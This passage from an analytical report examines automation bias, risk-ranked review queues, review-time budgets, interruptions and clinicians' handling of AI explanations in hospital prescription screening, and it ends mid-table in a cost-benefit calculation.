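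Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe a list of medicines in each of nine scenarios. Each list included one medicine that was clearly dangerous for the patient. The students had no tool in three scenarios. In another three, the tool correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and in the other three it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead.

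| | No tool | Correct tool | Faulty tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Both kinds of error were more common with the faulty tool than when students worked alone. The error rate rose by about 57 percentage points when the tool gave a false flag and by about 29 when it failed to flag a dangerous medicine. Students without a tool already missed half of the dangerous medicines. In most scenarios the missed medicine could have caused serious harm, and in one it could have been lethal.

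The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which was easy to open and contained the information they needed. The students had no time limit and no ward duties. Interruptions and longer medicine lists made no clear difference to automation bias, but the students did so badly even on the short lists that a small effect would have been hard to detect.

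The computer logs may help explain why the warning failed. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the same experiment, without the interrupted scenarios, to measure how long students spent reading the drug reference. In scenarios where they opened it, students spent 34% of their time there without a tool, 18% with the correct tool and 27% with the faulty one. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine with the faulty tool than with no tool.

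Looking up a medicine did not always help. Among students who opened the entry for a wrongly flagged medicine, 46% still left the medicine out, although the entry contradicted the flag. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera describe this as looking without seeing. In a 2018 analysis of the same experiment, they had found that students who missed the dangerous medicine experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it, which suggests they put in less effort. Providing explanations may therefore not be enough to catch errors, because people can open the right page without taking in what it says.

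Practising pharmacists might do better than students, who have little experience to check a tool against, but recent evidence on experienced staff comes mainly from diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also made accuracy lower than it was without AI. Both studies tested the effect of wrong advice, and neither measured how often experts miss an error because no flag appeared.

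A rough calculation shows how much the missing flags could matter. Suppose 100 prescriptions contain errors and the tool flags 80 of them. At the rate in the crossover study, the pharmacist accepts about 79 of the 80 correct flags. The total then depends on what happens to the other 20:

- If the pharmacist checks them as carefully as without a tool, 55% detection adds 11 errors, for a total of 90.
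- If the missing flags weaken checking as much as they did among the students, the pharmacist finds about five, for a total of 84.
- If nobody screens them, the total stays at 79.

All three totals are well above the 55 errors that the junior pharmacists would have caught alone. A good enough tool can improve safety even if people stop checking the prescriptions it doesn't flag. But if the tool flagged only half of the errors and nobody screened the rest of the prescriptions, the total would be about 49, and the hospital would have been better off without the tool.

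### Ranking the queue

A pharmacist can work through a ranked queue to the end, but when time runs out, the prescriptions at the bottom go through unscreened, even though nobody has decided that they are safe. How much this matters depends on how many serious errors have low scores.

Corny's group in Paris tested its tool, which combines rules with a trained model. In *Assessment of a hybrid decision support system using machine learning* (Levivien, Cavagna and colleagues, 2022), a clinical pharmacist reviewed 107 prescriptions with low risk scores and 313 with high ones. A multidisciplinary assessment then determined which problems were severe. Of the low-scoring prescriptions, 2.8% had severe problems, compared with 15.3% of the high-scoring ones. In daily use, the tool excluded 55% of the hospital's prescriptions from review.

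If those rates hold for the whole hospital, 1,000 prescriptions divide as follows:

- Ruled out: 550 × 2.8% = about 15 with a severe problem
- Left for review: 450 × 15.3% = about 69 with a severe problem

Pharmacists who review only the high-scoring prescriptions would therefore see 69 of the 84 prescriptions with severe problems, or 82%. Levivien and colleagues report that the tool detected 94% of severe problems, compared with 20% for a conventional system. The difference between 82% and 94% seems to come from the sample, which contained about three high-scoring prescriptions for every low-scoring one, although most prescriptions in the hospital had low scores.

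Whether catching 82% of severe cases is good depends on how many prescriptions the hospital reviewed before. Most French hospitals don't have enough pharmacists to review everything. A team that reviewed only 450 prescriptions, chosen at random, would see about 38 of the 84 severe cases, so the ranking roughly doubles the number it finds. A hospital that already reviews every prescription would lose the chance to catch the 15 severe cases the ranking misses.

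The estimate of 15 severe cases is very uncertain because it rests on three prescriptions. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.8% runs from about 1% to 8%, or five to 43 of the 550. Two of the three prescriptions had errors the tool could not have detected with the settings it had. A pharmacist who opened one of these would have seen a low score and no reason to doubt it.

Machine learning can also hide prescriptions that would otherwise be flagged, by suppressing alerts that staff would probably ignore. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a scoping review, found that these methods reduced the number of alerts. But only two of the studies it reviewed had used them in hospital practice, and none had tested its model on outside data.

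### Clearing prescriptions unseen

Chinese standards require hospitals to review every prescription before dispensing, and *Performance of large language models in prescription review* describes daily workloads of hundreds to thousands of prescriptions. Software does most of the reviewing at the Eye & ENT Hospital of Fudan University in Shanghai, which issued 2.56 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024, about 7,000 a day. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole year in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*.

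The system applies fixed rules as soon as the doctor writes a prescription. If the prescription breaks no rule, the system labels it "rational" and sends it straight to pricing and dispensing. About 95% of prescriptions went through this way. For the other 123,914, the outcome depended heavily on the alert level the hospital had assigned to the rule they broke.

| Alert level | What the doctor has to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
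|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The process stopped a third of all flagged prescriptions. The most common reason for a flag was a drug that did not fit the diagnosis, but the process stopped only 1.7% of those prescriptions because the hospital had set such alerts to the reminder level. Tang and colleagues consider this category low-risk. It also made up most of the errors in the crossover study, so the language model's gain in accuracy may overstate its value to patients.

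The system sent a prescription to a pharmacist only if the alert was a warning, the doctor had written a reason for keeping the prescription, and a pharmacist was online. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. Pharmacists reviewed 1,384 prescriptions this way during the year, fewer than one in 1,800, and the 30 seconds ran out on 295 of them. Pharmacists objected to 220, and doctors rejected 60 of the objections.

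Tang and colleagues report that the share of rational prescriptions rose from 95.2% to 96.8% when they excluded the stopped prescriptions. This calculation counts every unflagged prescription as correct. They acknowledge that they had no independent standard for checking those prescriptions, so they could not estimate how many errors the system missed.

In one reported case, the review software had been missing an error in prescriptions for mometasone, a steroid nasal spray. Children aged 3 to 11 should have one spray in each nostril, and adults two. The hospital's prescribing software filled in a default dose of 2, meaning two sprays per nostril. The review software read this as the total for both nostrils, which would be right for a child. If a doctor kept the default for a child, the prescription was for four sprays, twice the recommended dose, and the review software passed it.

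From January to March 2024, the system flagged two to four wrong mometasone doses a month. Pharmacists found that the two programs interpreted the number differently, and they rewrote the rule on April 15. The system flagged 1,799 prescriptions that month and 3,022 in May. Over the year, the process stopped 85% of the mometasone prescriptions it flagged.

The thousandfold figure measures detection. The overdoses were probably just as common before, in which case several thousand prescriptions with overdoses for children went through in the first three months of the year. They seem to have stayed common afterwards, since the yearly total implies about 1,800 flags a month from June to December. Doctors apparently kept accepting the default of 2. Changing the default for children would have prevented many of these errors.

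The process stopped 22% of all flagged prescriptions in March and 40% in May, but the share then gradually fell to 33% in December. That was almost exactly where the earlier trend would have taken it without the new rule. This comparison is weak, though, because the trend is based on only three months.

No one could have found the mometasone error by reviewing the system's explanations, because the affected prescriptions were not flagged and so had none. An explanation of why they passed would not have helped much either, since it would presumably have shown a dose of 2 and a limit of 2 for the child's age, which looks correct. To find the error, the pharmacists had to know how the spray works and how each program stored the dose.

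Random checks of unflagged prescriptions could expose this kind of error sooner. The wrong mometasone doses numbered about 1,800 a month, a little under 1% of the hospital's prescriptions. If they were equally common before the rule changed, a random sample of 300 prescriptions would have had a more than 90% chance of including at least one. The pharmacist checking it would still have seen only a 2 in the dose field, and would have had to ask whether it meant two sprays in total or two in each nostril.

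## How much time a pharmacist has for one prescription

A pharmacist needs time to find out what a 2 in a dose field means, or to check anything else the screen doesn't show. Published times for a pharmacist's review range from a few seconds to more than an hour. Much of this range exists because some researchers timed a single drug order, while others timed a review of everything a hospital patient takes or a long review that includes an interview.

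### What the published times cover

Pharmacists spend the least time when they review single orders. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes pharmacists in US hospitals evaluating orders one by one. In screen recordings at one academic medical centre, pharmacists spent an average of 8 seconds on orders for simple drugs and 19 to 24 seconds on more complicated ones. Nobody can read a patient's notes in 8 seconds, so these pharmacists presumably recognised the order as routine or already knew the patient.

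Reviews at a 70-ward hospital in Guangxi, China, are nearly as quick. *Drug closed-loop management system using mobile technology* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of three experienced pharmacists who complete each real-time review within 40 seconds. The hospital's computer checks the orders first, which must save the team some work. Wei and colleagues timed how long dispensing took but give no measurements for the reviews, so the 40 seconds may be a limit built into the process, like the 30 seconds that pharmacists had in Shanghai.

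Times rise to several minutes when the pharmacist reviews all of a patient's prescriptions. *Pharmacist Remote Review of Medication Prescriptions for Appropriateness in Pediatric Intensive Care* (Lazaryan, Abu-Kishk and colleagues, 2016) reports times for an experienced pharmacist in Israel who reviewed prescriptions for a seven-bed children's intensive care unit from the pharmacy. The reported time is 8.9 minutes per record, plus 0.8 minutes for each additional drug. The 8.9 minutes seems to be the baseline of a statistical model, so a typical review took longer. By this formula, a child on four drugs (the median in the study) would take 11 or 12 minutes to review, and the median first review took 13. Some of that time went on paperwork, because doctors wrote the orders by hand and the pharmacist filled in a checklist with references.

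The formula helps explain why the other figures are so much lower. Pharmacists probably spend most of the time opening the record and understanding the patient, and each extra drug adds only 48 seconds. A pharmacist who already knows the patient, or who never opens the record, can skip the longest part.

In *Pharmaceutical Analysis of Inpatient Prescriptions*, Butruille, Cirnat and colleagues followed 16 pharmacists at five French hospitals as they reviewed prescriptions for 140 patients. Reviews took 5 minutes 29 seconds on average, excluding interruptions, and ranged from 30 seconds to 15 minutes. In the quickest 13% of reviews, which averaged 2.8 minutes, pharmacists read only the list of prescriptions. These patients might have few drugs or a standard surgical protocol, but the pharmacist couldn't know that before opening the list. In another 22% of reviews, which averaged 7 minutes,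 pharmacists consulted many sources and usually made a recommendation to the doctor.

Other figures include work besides screening. Pharmacists in two Norwegian emergency departments spent 14 minutes 39 seconds per patient, according to *How Do Pharmacists Distribute Their Work Time during a Clinical Intervention Trial*. This included collecting medication histories from patients, relatives and other pharmacies, as well as documentation, which took 16% of the observed time.

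A full medication review takes much longer. In *Development and Piloting of an Algorithm to Select Older Patients*, it took an average of 66 minutes for patients with a low complexity score and 77 minutes for those with a high one. Just under half of that time was spent talking with the patient. The analysis, the part closest to prescription screening, took 15 to 19 minutes.

*Assessment of medication review among pharmacy professionals in the UAE* (Assadi, Beshir and colleagues, 2025) relied on pharmacists' own estimates of how long a review takes. Among those who carried out reviews, 85.6% said a simple patient took less than 15 minutes, and 63.7% said a complex one took 15 to 30 minutes. Many respondents worked in community pharmacies, and people often misjudge how long their work takes, so these answers are a weak guide to how long a hospital pharmacist has while other prescriptions wait.

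### Where the minutes go

The French pharmacists spent 91% of their review time looking for information and 9% passing it on. In an average review, they spent about two minutes on the list of prescriptions, a minute and a half on the medical record and 43 seconds on laboratory results. Alerts from the prescribing software took up 1.8% of the time, or about six seconds per patient. A 20-second explanation would take more than three times as long, although pharmacists might be willing to spend longer on a more useful tool.

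The medical record was the most demanding source. Pharmacists who had been chatting to the researchers went quiet when they opened it. Laboratory results have a fixed layout, so a pharmacist can go straight to the platelet count, but the reason a doctor stopped a drug could be anywhere in the notes. Butruille and colleagues also found that departments and hospitals organised their records differently, and that surgical departments recorded less information about treatment that pharmacists could use.

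Easier access to information doesn't always make a review shorter. In *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system*, McLeod, Karampatakis and colleagues (2019) observed seven pharmacists on two wards of an English teaching hospital before and after an electronic system replaced paper drug charts. Screening took 16 minutes longer per ten patients with the new system, and not having to look for charts saved only two minutes. In interviews, the pharmacists said screening was more efficient because they could see the medicines, notes and blood results together. But they also looked at the notes and results more often, which took time. The observations ended three months after the change, so part of the increase may have come from learning the system.

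Screening also has to fit around other work. In *A cross-country time and motion study*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2019) observed 20 pharmacists for 413 hours on hospital wards in Sydney and the south of England. After both hospitals introduced electronic systems, medication review took 27.5% of the pharmacists' ward time in Sydney and 33.8% in England. Over an eight-hour day, that would be 2.2 to 2.7 hours. They spent the rest on tasks such as taking medication histories, talking to colleagues and patients, and organising supplies.

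### Interruptions and multitasking

*Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018) defines an interruption as an outside event that makes a person change tasks, and multitasking as doing two tasks in parallel. For a pharmacist, a phone call that halts a chemotherapy check is an interruption, and scrolling through blood results while answering a nurse's question is multitasking.

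After an interruption, the pharmacist has to remember where the check stopped. If the phone rings after the pharmacist has checked the kidney result but before the platelet count, they may resume with the dose and never look at the platelets.

A pharmacist who multitasks doesn't have to return to an interrupted task, but gives neither task full attention. *Teaching and evaluating multitasking ability in emergency medicine residents* explains that people who seem to do two things at once are switching rapidly between them, especially when both tasks need the same kind of thinking. The pharmacist may have the platelet count on the screen while listening to the nurse and not notice that it is low.

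Interruption rates depend heavily on where the pharmacist works. On the Sydney wards, pharmacists were interrupted 4.0 times an hour before the electronic system was introduced, and the rate did not change afterwards. In England, it fell from 3.2 to 2.5. Interruptions seem to be more frequent in dispensing. Pharmacy Daily reports that a Monash University review of 51 studies found 5 to 20 interruptions and distractions an hour, and Australian Pharmacist's *High interruption rates threaten patient safety* identifies phone calls as the main source.

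Longer checks are more likely to be interrupted. If four interruptions an hour arrive at random, about one in eight two-minute checks will include at least one, compared with nearly one in three checks that take five and a half minutes. At 20 interruptions an hour, about half of two-minute checks will be interrupted.

Pharmacists appear to multitask fairly little. Observers recorded multitasking for 4.4% of pharmacists' time at a children's hospital and 8.6% in a hospital dispensary. In *Time distribution for pharmacists conducting a randomized controlled trial*, pharmacists completed 110.2 hours of tasks in 109.1 hours, so they did two things at once for only about 1% of the time. Working on a research trial may have protected them from some of the usual demands. Observers also can't see when a pharmacist is worrying about the next patient while reading about the current one.

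Emergency doctors work in much more disruptive conditions. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues shadowed 36 of them at a Sydney hospital and saw 28 prescribe. The doctors multitasked 4.6% of the time overall but 20.1% of the time while prescribing, when they were also interrupted 9.4 times an hour. *Emergency Physician Use of Cognitive Strategies to Manage Interruptions* (2017) reports that 18 doctors in other emergency departments, when interrupted, switched to the new task immediately 75.4% of the time and did both tasks at once 22.2% of the time. They delayed or refused fewer than 2% of interruptions, although finishing the current step first would have left them less to remember.

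In Sydney, a pharmacist who had not seen the observation records later checked the doctors' 239 medication orders for errors. Clinical errors, such as prescribing a drug that would worsen the patient's other illness, were 2.8 times as common when someone had interrupted the doctor. Interruptions had no clear effect on procedural errors, such as leaving out the dose frequency or using an unapproved abbreviation. Doctors who multitasked made 1.9 times as many procedural errors.

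Westbrook, Raban and colleagues suggest that choosing the right drug takes more thought than writing the order correctly, so interruptions harm the choice more. Doctors with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, made fewer errors of both kinds, as expected if interruptions make people lose their place. But the doctors made only 27 clinical errors, so the estimated effect of interruptions is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 6.5 times. Difficult prescriptions may also take longer and so be interrupted more often, in which case the difficulty caused some of the extra errors.

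Evidence from other studies of doctors is mixed. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions had no detectable effect on diagnosis. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review, found that interruptions were associated with higher mental workload and delayed tasks, but only one of its studies linked them to more errors. *Multitasking behaviors and provider outcomes in emergency department physicians* describes the evidence linking multitasking to errors as inconsistent. Interruptions may do more harm to work with many separate steps, such as prescription screening, than to a single diagnostic judgement. The Sydney results are therefore probably the closer comparison, even though they come from doctors writing on paper charts.

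### Workload and missed errors

Gorbach and colleagues counted the errors that got past pharmacists during order verification at a large hospital in Houston. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) reports that 50 pharmacists handled about 1.9 million orders in a year and that staff reported 92 errors. The risk of error was highest when pharmacists verified more than 400 orders each per shift. If the shift lasted eight hours, a pharmacist verifying 400 orders would have 72 seconds for each one, assuming no breaks or other work.

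*Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, a thesis on the same data, found that the error rate per order also rose with the number of orders per pharmacist, so the additional errors weren't due only to the larger number of orders. The rate also differed by type of shift, type of day and the number of pharmacists on duty. A busy shift may therefore have been riskier partly because it fell at night or on a weekend, or because there were fewer colleagues to ask.

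The overall rate was 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, or about one in 20,500. This count includes only errors that somebody noticed and chose to report, because the hospital's reporting system was voluntary. In the Chinese crossover study, where senior pharmacists independently checked every prescription, two junior pharmacists working alone missed 28 errors in 213 prescriptions. The Houston data are therefore better evidence that the risk of error rises with workload than of how many errors pharmacists miss.

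Even so, a hospital can use the 400-order threshold to estimate staffing. The Houston hospital handled about 5,200 orders a day, so it would need 13 daily pharmacist shifts for order verification to keep the average at or below 400 per shift. Orders don't arrive evenly, so it would need more to avoid overload at the busiest times. The threshold comes from one hospital in 2011 and 2012, and a safe number elsewhere would depend on how complicated the patients are and what the software already checks.

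Pharmacists' accounts also connect workload with errors. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of pharmacists in Nebraska, a third had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months. They blamed most of the problems they described on workloads that made them rush. In *When procedures meet practice in community pharmacies* (Thomas, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2016), community pharmacy staff in England and Wales said they often tried to complete several tasks at once, which led to occasional shortcuts. People who have made a mistake may overestimate how much pressure contributed to it, but both accounts are consistent with the pattern in Houston.

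Studies of prescribing doctors don't show the same pattern. Westbrook, Raban and colleagues found no association between errors and how busy the emergency department was. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, a study at a Chinese women and children's hospital, found no close relationship between doctors' prescribing workload and their error rate. Errors there seemed to depend more on how many drugs a prescription contained.

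One possible reason for the difference is that doctors in a crowded department can let the queue grow, so they don't always have less time to write each prescription. A pharmacist who has to clear a fixed number of orders before the shift ends has less time for each one when that number rises.

Doctors can still have very little time. One doctor in *A qualitative study on the challenges in deprescribing for elderly patients* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described seeing 30 patients in a morning clinic. If the clinic lasts four hours, the doctor has eight minutes per patient for the conversation, the examination, the notes and the prescription. Reading a tool's explanation for every prescription would use some of those eight minutes.

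### A time budget for explanations

A pharmacist who had to screen 240 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift would have two minutes for each, slightly less than the 2.33 minutes that the junior pharmacists in the Chinese crossover study took without the tool. Reading an explanation of about 80 words would take 20 seconds.

If every prescription has an explanation, reading them all takes 80 minutes, or a sixth of the shift. If the tool explains only the prescriptions it flags, and it flags 5% of them, the pharmacist has 12 explanations to read, which takes four minutes.

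Reading is often the smaller part of the work, however. To judge whether a flag is right, the pharmacist may have to open the patient's record. The extra time is:

extra time = prescriptions × share with an explanation × (reading time + time in the record)

The French pharmacists spent a little over two minutes reviewing each patient's medical record and laboratory results, so two minutes is a reasonable estimate for an ordinary check. A difficult case could easily take five minutes. The table uses flag rates close to those of three tools already described, and a round figure of 10%.

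| Share of prescriptions flagged | Flags per shift | Reading only | Reading plus 2 minutes in the record | Reading plus 5 minutes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (fixed rules in Shanghai) | 12 | 4 min | 28 min | 64 min |
| 10% | 24 | 8 min | 56 min | 128 min |
| 19% (anticoagulant system in Seoul) | 45 | 15 min | 105 min | 240 min |
| 36% (language model in the crossover study) | 87 | 29 min | 203 min | 464 min |

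At a 5% flag rate, the pharmacist can read every explanation and check every record in less than half an hour. At Seoul's rate, doing the same takes 105 minutes, which leaves an average of 94 seconds for the ordinary check of each prescription. At the language model's rate, spending five minutes in the record for each flag would take almost the entire shift. That rate was high partly because 29% of the prescriptions in the study were wrong. The table counts all time in the record as extra, but a pharmacist who would have opened the record anyway spends extra time only on reading the explanation.

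The budget of 120 seconds per prescription is generous because it leaves out interruptions and other work. Four interruptions an hour make 32 in a shift. If each takes a minute and the pharmacist needs another 30 seconds to refocus, they lose 48 minutes, and the time per prescription falls to 108 seconds. A pharmacist who spends only 33.8% of the day on medication review, like those on the English wards, has 162 minutes for it. For the same 240 prescriptions, that is about 40 seconds each, and reading a 20-second explanation for every one would take half of that time. In practice, a ward pharmacist with so little time would screen fewer prescriptions.

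The more flags are false, the more time a pharmacist spends for each real error found. At the first Seoul hospital, 13.6% of flags were correct, so about six of the 45 flags in the table would be real errors. Reading every explanation and spending two minutes in each record would take the pharmacist 105 minutes, or about 17 minutes for each real error. If half of the flags were correct, each real error would take less than five minutes.

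An explanation could also save time if it made a false flag clear enough for the pharmacist to dismiss without opening the record. Each explanation takes 20 seconds to read and each avoided search saves two minutes, so the explanations would save time overall if they made the search unnecessary for more than one flag in six. That seems achievable when most flags are false. For a rule-based alert about a missing laxative, the pharmacist may need only a glance to see that the patient doesn't need one.

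But the pharmacist saves those two minutes by not checking the record, where last week's count of 210 would have shown that the platelet result was false.

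## Why pharmacists and doctors skip or misread explanations

A pharmacist with two minutes per prescription has little time to read an explanation, but people also skip explanations when they have time to spare. The most detailed evidence comes from the Bournemouth think-aloud study, in which pharmacists and doctors screened chemotherapy prescriptions with a mock AI tool. *Explainable Recommendations and Calibrated Trust* (Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants applied the explanation in 46% of cases and skipped or misapplied it in the rest.

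### Sixteen clinicians and 160 explanations

The researchers recruited 12 pharmacists and four doctors from three UK hospitals, all of whom often used decision-support software. Each participant screened ten prescriptions for invented patients and saw one explanation for each prescription. Each of the five kinds of explanation appeared twice, once with a correct recommendation and once with a wrong one, so the advice was wrong in 80 of the 160 interactions. A medical oncologist helped design the cases, and the researchers made them hard enough that the right answer wasn't obvious.

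In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they work while a researcher watches and records them. The researchers told participants that they were studying how practitioners use AI tools and that this tool could provide explanations. They waited until afterwards to say that explanations were the main subject, because participants who knew this might have read them more carefully than usual. After the last prescription, they asked participants why they had done particular things and how they would explain the tool's recommendations in their own words.

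Participants applied about 74 of the 160 explanations and skipped or misapplied about 86. Skipping meant deciding without reading the explanation thoroughly, even if they glanced at it. Misapplying meant paying attention to the explanation but using it badly. *Explainable recommendation*, a companion paper with the same title as the study's protocol, describes one participant who skipped a global explanation and later couldn't remember it, and another who skipped a local and a counterfactual explanation but still remembered the gist of both.

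The 46% describes what participants did with the explanations, not whether their decisions were correct. Naiseh and colleagues don't report how often participants accepted wrong advice, and a person can apply an explanation properly and still make the wrong decision, as with the false platelet count. The 160 interactions also came from only 16 people, so the figure is less precise than if each had come from a different person. One person who habitually skipped explanations could account for ten of them. The researchers describe the study as qualitative and say it needs testing on a larger scale.

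The two papers also describe the participants differently. The companion paper lists eight doctors and eight pharmacists, and one of those doctors is listed as a pharmacist in the main paper. The results therefore can't show whether pharmacists skip more explanations than doctors do.

### Five reasons for skipping

Some participants weren't curious about the explanation. One said, "I did not feel that could add something new to me." Participants also tended to go quiet when an explanation contained a lot of information. Naiseh and colleagues suggest that people may be more curious when a recommendation surprises them. If so, a strange flag would get more attention than a plausible one. A pharmacist would expect a rejection based on a platelet count of 60, so they wouldn't be curious about it even if the count were wrong.

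Other participants saw the explanation as an obstacle to finishing the task, which Naiseh and colleagues call "perceived goal impediment". One liked the explanations in general but thought that doctors and pharmacists were "too busy to validate each decision with an explanation". Another couldn't see how they would work "in everyday prescriptions screening". The researchers compare this with how people avoid online advertisements, because an unwanted message can feel like a threat to their freedom to decide. They didn't test that idea, and impatience could lead to the same behavior.

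A third complaint was that explanations repeated what participants already knew. One said the average pharmacist did not need to see every factor, since "some of them are just simple rules". Another objected to a counterfactual about a patient's age because "we all know that". A trainee might learn something from seeing that kidney function affects a dose, while a specialist learns only that the tool considered it. Even that can be useful. For example, the language model in the Chinese crossover study had no access to kidney results, which a pharmacist would want to know before relying on its approval of a dose.

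Long explanations also discourage people from reading them. One participant ignored a global explanation, saying "It could be useful, but I won't bother digging what does that mean", but read a counterfactual, which was shorter. Another usually looked at only the first three or four values, which is sensible if the list puts the most important facts first. Some of these lists can be very long. In later design sessions, the same team used a global explanation that ranked more than 30 facts, according to the protocol, *Explainable recommendation*.

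Length can't be the only reason participants skipped explanations, though. Naiseh and colleagues counted an error as systematic only if it occurred with all five kinds of explanation, so participants must also have skipped some of the confidence displays, which can be as short as a single number.

The last reason was that some explanations had little to do with the participants' work. One counterfactual was that the prescription would have passed if the patient were 50. One participant called this "irrational" because nobody can change a patient's age. They had expected a blood test or something else staff could act on. Another participant skipped a global explanation because it didn't show how the facts about the patient were related.

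The age counterfactual could help a pharmacist judge the tool's advice, even though it is useless as a suggestion. Suppose the tool rejects a prescription for a 70-year-old but would have confirmed it for a 50-year-old with identical blood results. Age must then have played a part in the rejection, so a pharmacist who knows that the treatment is suitable at 70 has a reason to doubt the tool. A pharmacist who dismisses the explanation as irrational misses this clue. The designer could have made it much easier to spot by stating that the patient's age had affected the result.

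### Five ways of misapplying

Participants sometimes misunderstood explanations. When a global explanation gave blood tests a high weight, one participant took this as a sign of bias and asked whether staff should "screen all prescriptions only on blood results". But a model can give one fact a high weight and still use the others.

Another participant thought that "44% certainty in a diagnosis is a good value", but the screening tool had only two options, confirm or reject. If the percentage was accurate, advice with 44% certainty was more likely to be wrong than right. The same figure might be good for a diagnosis, for example if the patient could have any of ten diseases.

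Naiseh and colleagues also count mistrust as a way of misapplying explanations. One participant wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had checked the explanation, and another wanted to know which hospital's data it covered, because the answer "could completely change my opinion". These are good questions, since a model trained at one hospital may do worse at another. Mistrust is a mistake only if it leads someone to reject correct advice, and the published quotations don't show whether that happened.

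Some people looked for evidence for what they already thought. When the tool showed similar past patients, one pharmacist looked for examples "that I've already experienced in the past". Suppose the tool shows five past patients, three with rejected prescriptions and two with confirmed ones. A pharmacist who already wants to confirm the current prescription can find a familiar case among the two confirmed ones and stop reading.

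Some participants also overestimated how well they understood the tool. One said that the explanations in the first two cases were often enough to predict how the AI worked, and another was confident that they could tell how it worked. Both failed to answer more detailed questions in the interview. Each participant saw only two explanations of each kind, so they had little basis for judging.

Finally, participants fell into habits and gradually lost interest in the details of the explanations. One said, "I think this is similar to the previous explanation." This happened over only ten prescriptions, half of which came with wrong advice. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each prescription reviews ten in 20 minutes.

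Some participants eventually overlooked the explanation, which sounds more like skipping it than misapplying it. The researchers used their judgement to distinguish the two, and one researcher did most of the analysis while the others reviewed it. The combined figure of 54% is probably more reliable than any split between skipping and misapplying.

Several of the paper's examples are at least partly faults in the explanations, although its subtitle calls skipping and misapplying them "user errors". A designer chose to show a certainty of 44% without saying that it was worse than a coin toss, and software produced a counterfactual that required the patient to be younger. Naiseh and colleagues seem to agree that the explanations are partly at fault, since most of their remedies change the design.

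### What reading costs and what it gains

Skipping an explanation can be reasonable if reading it takes effort and rarely changes the decision. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. If that is correct, over-reliance isn't inevitable, and explanations should reduce it when they make checking much easier.

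Five experiments tested this with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route through the maze. When the advice was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

| What the researchers varied | People in the comparison | Result |
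|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a route drawn on it | 340 | The route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
| Route drawn on the maze or written as directions | 340 | People over-relied less with the drawn route; written directions were no better than no explanation |
| How obvious the AI's mistakes were | 286 | Over-reliance fell to zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
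| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | People over-relied less for the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more in harder mazes and for drawn routes |

The first three comparisons share some participants, so their participant counts add up to more than 731. The result of zero comes from only 15 people. In the last experiment, people valued a drawn route at about 19 credits more than written directions, out of 100, or roughly two cents a maze. The researchers had expected explanations to matter less to people who enjoy mental effort, but found no clear sign of this in the largest mazes.

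The size of the maze matters because an explanation has to save work to be useful. Following a drawn route is much easier than finding the way out of a large maze, but in a small maze both are about equally easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one, people estimated the calories in a photograph of food, and checking the AI's figures for each ingredient was about as much work as making their own estimate.

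Explanations save pharmacists more time on some screening decisions than on others. If a patient takes 15 drugs, there are 105 possible pairs, and finding one dangerous interaction among them is slow. If the tool names the interaction, the pharmacist can check it with one search in a drug reference. But a pharmacist can see at once that a platelet count is low, so an explanation that points to it saves almost no time.

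In the experiments, an explanation that showed a route through a wall proved that the AI was wrong, but an explanation of a prescription flag seldom contains such proof. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were "perfect", and that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily tell users whether a prediction is true. They also warn that the results may not apply to high-stakes decisions. The experiments are therefore good evidence that effort and reward affect checking, but weak evidence that pharmacists would catch more errors by reading more explanations.

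For a pharmacist, the same weighing of costs and benefits gives a simple rule. Reading an explanation is worthwhile when:

chance that the advice is wrong × added chance of catching the mistake × harm avoided > cost of the reading time

Suppose 5% of the tool's advice is wrong, and reading the explanation raises the chance of noticing a mistake by 10 percentage points. Each reading then has a 0.5% chance (0.05 × 0.10) of catching an error that the pharmacist would otherwise have missed. At 20 seconds per reading, catching one such error takes an average of 200 readings, or about 67 minutes. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

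| Chance that the advice is wrong | Added chance of catching the mistake | Readings per extra error caught | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 points | 1,000 | 333 minutes |
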